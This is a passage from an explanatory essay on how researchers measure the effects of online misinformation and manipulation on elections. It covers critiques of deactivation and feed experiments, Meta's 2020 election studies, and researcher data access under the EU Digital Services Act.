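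This experiment is better evidence about deception than the other two, but it did not test a manipulation campaign, because a source can publish falsehoods for years without trying to sway an election. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' conclusion is also about immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs, not votes. Many false posts also come from ordinary users. Of the 114,000 false posts that González-Bailón and colleagues studied, only about 16,000 came from sources that met a similar definition of "untrustworthy", so the experiment may have left much of the rest in people's feeds.

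### Whether small effects on individuals settle the matter

Some researchers think these findings show that the public worries about the wrong thing. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that journalists and politicians greatly overstate how much misinformation a typical person sees. Their best example is the Internet Research Agency's reach of 126 million people on Facebook. The press repeated this number constantly, but paid much less attention to an estimate that the agency's posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. (Two of the paper's five authors, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, also worked on the US 2020 study.)

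Budak and colleagues think misinformation is most likely to cause real harm among its heaviest consumers, and they want platforms to report exposure in that group. They suspect that the problem is worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have little data.

Budak and colleagues' argument is more reassuring about elections than about violence. A few radicalised people can commit a hate crime, but changing an election result usually takes thousands of votes, and many of the heaviest consumers already have firm political loyalties. The argument is less reassuring about turnout, because a campaign to keep people at home can target a small group who would otherwise vote for the other side. The experiment on untrustworthy sources found no effects among heavily exposed participants either, though people who volunteer for academic research may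 not include many of the extremists Budak and colleagues have in mind.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, doubt that such experiments can answer the question at all. One of their objections is that removing something does not necessarily undo its effects. If long-time users of a language app stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, voters had spent years forming an opinion of Trump by 2020, so five weeks without Facebook might not change it even if Facebook had helped to form it.

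They also object that spillover can hide an effect, because people whose feeds contain no political advertisements still talk to friends who saw them.

The deactivation team had already listed some of these problems as limitations, including the short period and the possibility that removing Facebook from a whole society would have different effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues respond that these problems are fundamental barriers to drawing causal conclusions. They also cite the possible shift in votes, which they give as 2.6%, as a sign that experiments can be too small to confirm effects that would matter in an election. That figure uses a scale that counts each vote switcher twice. The equivalent change in Trump's share of the two-party vote is 1.16 points, still enough to decide a close race.

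The objection about history is strong for social media's effects on politics over a decade. It is weaker for a campaign in the last weeks before an election, because a late message has little time to build up lasting effects, and Kalla and Broockman found that early persuasion fades.

The objection about friends is harder to answer. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, most of the estimated extra votes came through close friends, which the researchers could detect because the experiment included nearly all of Facebook's adult American users. The advertising experiment covered fewer than 37,000 of roughly 250 million Facebook users, so nearly all of a participant's friends still saw political advertisements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would prefer to assign whole circles of friends and family to the same condition, which they say no existing experiment has done. Doing so would require far more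 participants, and everyone in each circle would have to agree to take part.

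## Who controls the data, and can research run with a platform be trusted?

Social media companies log which posts they show each user because they need those records to rank posts and charge advertisers. Researchers can record some exposures themselves, as Kim and colleagues did with advertisements. But if nobody notices a manipulation campaign until after the election, only the platform can look up who saw it, and only if it has kept the records.

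### Privacy and evidence

Aral and Eckles feared that platforms might not keep the data needed to study manipulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and users can often have their data deleted. These rules protect people from surveillance, but they can also lead platforms to delete evidence of a manipulation campaign before anyone knows to look for it. The first comprehensive outside analyses of Russia's 2016 campaign appeared more than two years after the election.

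They had a similar worry about the DETOUR Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2019. It mainly targeted "dark patterns", designs that trick people into giving up their data, but it would also have required large platforms to get users' informed consent before running behavioural experiments on them. That requirement could have outlawed the routine ranking tests that step 3 relies on. The bill's supporters had a point, though, because Facebook never asked the 61 million people in its 2010 voting experiment whether they wanted to take part, and the experiment changed how many of them voted.

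The essay's proposals also create a privacy problem. Aral and Eckles recognised that matching voters by phone location might be a misuse of the data. If a file combining people's addresses, reading and voting records leaked, it would be very useful to the next manipulation campaign.

One partial remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal almost nothing about whether any particular person is in the data. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes estimates less precise. The lost precision matters when researchers are looking for an effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

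The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Keys to the Kingdom* argues that the GDPR already allows platforms to share personal data with researchers, for example when users consent. If so, platforms can't simply blame the law when they refuse. But they can't share records they have already deleted.

Aral returned to this conflict in his book *The Hype Machine* (2020), calling it the "transparency paradox". The public wants platforms to allow inspection but also to protect users' data. Aral argued that platforms had to become more transparent and more secure at the same time. Eckles testified before a US Senate subcommittee in December 2021 about algorithmic transparency and how to assess the effects of ranking.

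### Social Science One

In their essay, Aral and Eckles complained about delays at Social Science One, a project to give outside scholars access to Facebook's data. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Potential Solutions*, charitable foundations paid for the project's grants, and scholars could publish without restrictions from Facebook. The project announced its first grants in April 2019, but Facebook still hadn't supplied the promised data in August, when the essay appeared.

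Facebook released the main dataset in 2020. It covers links shared on the site and how often users viewed them, with some noise added to the counts to protect privacy. In 2021 the company admitted it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, noted that Facebook had not updated the data since 2022.

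The dataset is useful for step 1, cataloging exposure to manipulation, because it shows which links reached many people. It doesn't help with step 2, combining exposure data with voting data, because it contains totals rather than individual records that could be matched to the voter file.

### The rules of the US 2020 study

The US 2020 study gave academics much deeper access. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose its other 15 members, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Meta invited people through messages at the top of their feeds, and only those who gave informed consent took part in the experiments.

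The researchers preregistered their analyses, declaring in advance what they would test and how. This makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result or search the data for a favorable one. The lead academics had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta said it could not restrict the findings.

But Meta's staff ran the systems and made the changes to people's feeds, and the academics depended on them to know how those feeds were working. Meta was also closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

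Asking users for consent made the sample less representative in an experiment that removed reshared posts. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and participants who kept their ordinary feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user. The team weighted the results to make the participants resemble Facebook's users more closely, but weighting can correct only for measured differences.

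Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison evaluated the project's rigour as its independent observer. Iyer quotes him calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But Wagner also concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He did not think future collaborations should copy the project, and he titled his article about it *Independence by permission*.

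The praise and the criticism are compatible, because a company can influence which questions researchers ask without falsifying the answers. If Wagner is right, readers have more reason to trust each experiment's result than to assume that the experiments covered the most important questions.

### The chronological feed experiment

One of these experiments shows how control of the systems can matter even when nobody tampers with the findings. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The team randomly chose some of them to see the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's usual ranking.

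On Facebook, Iyer reports, the new feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed. People spent much less time on both platforms, but the team found no detectable change in polarisation, knowledge about the election or whether people said they had voted.

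Bagchi and colleagues object that the experiment by Guess and colleagues does not show whether Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, because the algorithm was not in its normal state. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed they used as their comparison.

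Bagchi and colleagues used the Social Science One data to estimate how much this mattered. They looked at views of more than a thousand news outlets over about a year and found that the untrustworthy outlets' share fell by around 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Guess and colleagues found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. So for every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. If the measures had this effect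 only from election day on, which was a little over half of the experiment, the gap would have been about 32% without them.

In either case, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. But the calculation mixes two measures. Bagchi and colleagues counted news from outlets rated poorly for factual reporting, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

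Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency measures limit how far their results generalise but do not invalidate the experiment. They are right about the comparison they made, between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn. But Bagchi and colleagues show that the autumn feed was not Facebook's everyday feed, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate what the algorithm does in an ordinary month.

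The finding about attitudes is somewhat more reliable. If the emergency measures removed untrustworthy content from the algorithmic feed, they made the contrast between the groups larger, and the team still detected no effect. But the everyday feed might differ in other ways that matter for polarisation, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that some of the other results might not replicate either.

The academics had registered their plans, but Meta had no duty to register its changes to the feed. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They do not show that Meta did this, and the company had an obvious other motive, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently,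 which would let researchers check without guessing at motives.

### What outsiders can get now

During this debate, researchers lost much of the access they already had. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle closed in the middle of the US election campaign. Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but according to Tech Policy Press' *There is more online election discourse than ever but researchers see less*, data from platforms' access programmes is often inaccurate or too limited to be useful.

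The main development toward opening platform data to researchers is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. It creates a legal right of access for research on "systemic risks", including harm to elections. Ohme and Seiling (2026) describe two routes in *Finally, Access*. One covers data that anyone can see on the platform. The other lets vetted researchers request private data, including the exposure logs that Aral and Eckles said were missing.

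The second route is slow by design. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the procedure:

- Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
- The coordinator in the country where the platform is established has 80 working days to approve or reject the application, and can extend this.
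- If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial considerations are not automatic grounds for refusing.
- The coordinator decides how researchers will see the data. It can require them to work inside a secure system without taking a copy away.

Applications for data access opened in October 2025. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 and were still assessing them, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

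One team applied on the first day and was rejected on February 19. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's independence and data security. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The rejection suggests that smaller research groups will struggle, though a single case doesn't show that the system is unworkable, and better paperwork might fix some of these faults.

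Researchers don't need a coordinator's approval for public data, which should make it easier to get, but they first have to satisfy the platform. Tech Policy Press' *In critical condition* reports that most applications take one or two months, though some platforms have taken more than 200 days to respond. X's terms forbid the "monitoring [of] sensitive events", which could easily be read to include an election.

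The Commission has begun to enforce this part of the law. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access. In December it found that X had broken the law's transparency and data access rules and fined the company. Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent* gives the amount as €120 million.

X then promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop banning them from collecting public data automatically. The European Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how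 X would audit the changes.

Even if Article 40 works well, it will cover only part of the 2019 proposal. Researchers could in principle request exposure logs and records of a platform's routine tests, which would supply the data for steps 1 and 3. But the research must concern risks in the EU, so the law is of little use for studying an American election. And few European countries publish anything like the US voter file, so researchers there would have to find another way to learn who voted.

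In Britain, which has left the EU, an independent taskforce spent a year gathering evidence on access to social media data. It reported on September 9, 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers to studying online harms, including misinformation, and it proposed steps towards a more secure system of data access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

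### Experiments without permission

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working without the platform. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare the available methods, using ratings they agreed among themselves. They rate experiments run by platforms as the most realistic and the easiest to scale up, but the hardest for others to repeat. Surveys and simulated networks give researchers much more control, but the setting is unlike real social media. Browser extensions fall in between. They can relabel or rearrange posts on a volunteer's screen but cannot change which posts the platform sends.

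Condom-Tibau and colleagues are most interested in open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and apps. A researcher could write a feed that hides a known campaign's posts from a random half of its users, and an app that records which posts everyone else views. This would let the researcher measure exposure and assign it randomly without the company's approval.

A researcher-run feed would also have serious limits. People have to choose to use it, which makes it easy to ask for consent but hard to recruit a large or typical sample. Participants still talk to everyone else on the network, so spillover remains a problem. Building and maintaining the software takes skills that many social scientists don't have. A campaign aimed at Facebook users may never appear on Bluesky, and a new feed can't recover what people saw in a past election.

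Researchers can also leave the platform unchanged and instead change what people choose to watch. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. They encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some of these creators mostly discussed politics, while others mostly covered other subjects and only occasionally raised a political issue. For comparison, some participants received recommendations for entirely non-political creators, and others received none.

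Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched, so the team also offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. People who took the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. The policy views of those who followed either kind of progressive creator moved left by roughly 0.1 standard deviations relative to those who followed non-political creators. Those who followed the mostly political creators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris.

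This is some of the best evidence that social media content can affect vote choice, and it contrasts with the mostly null results of removing content or leaving a platform. Adding months of videos from people whom viewers come to trust may be a stronger treatment than taking away a few advertisements. But the creators were not running a covert campaign, and participants were paid to remember the videos, unlike most people who see a troll's posts. The quizzes also increased total social media use by about 10%. Participants who followed non-political creators became more conservative, which Chmel and colleagues attribute to their spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. The team did not have access to the full feeds, so it could not observe everything else that participants saw.

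The experiment did not detect any effect on turnout, which the team checked against the voter file, but it was too small to settle whether there was one. Even if the researchers had divided all 4,716 people into two equal groups, and 65% of them normally voted, a simple comparison would have had a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, seven times the effect of Facebook's 2010 reminder.
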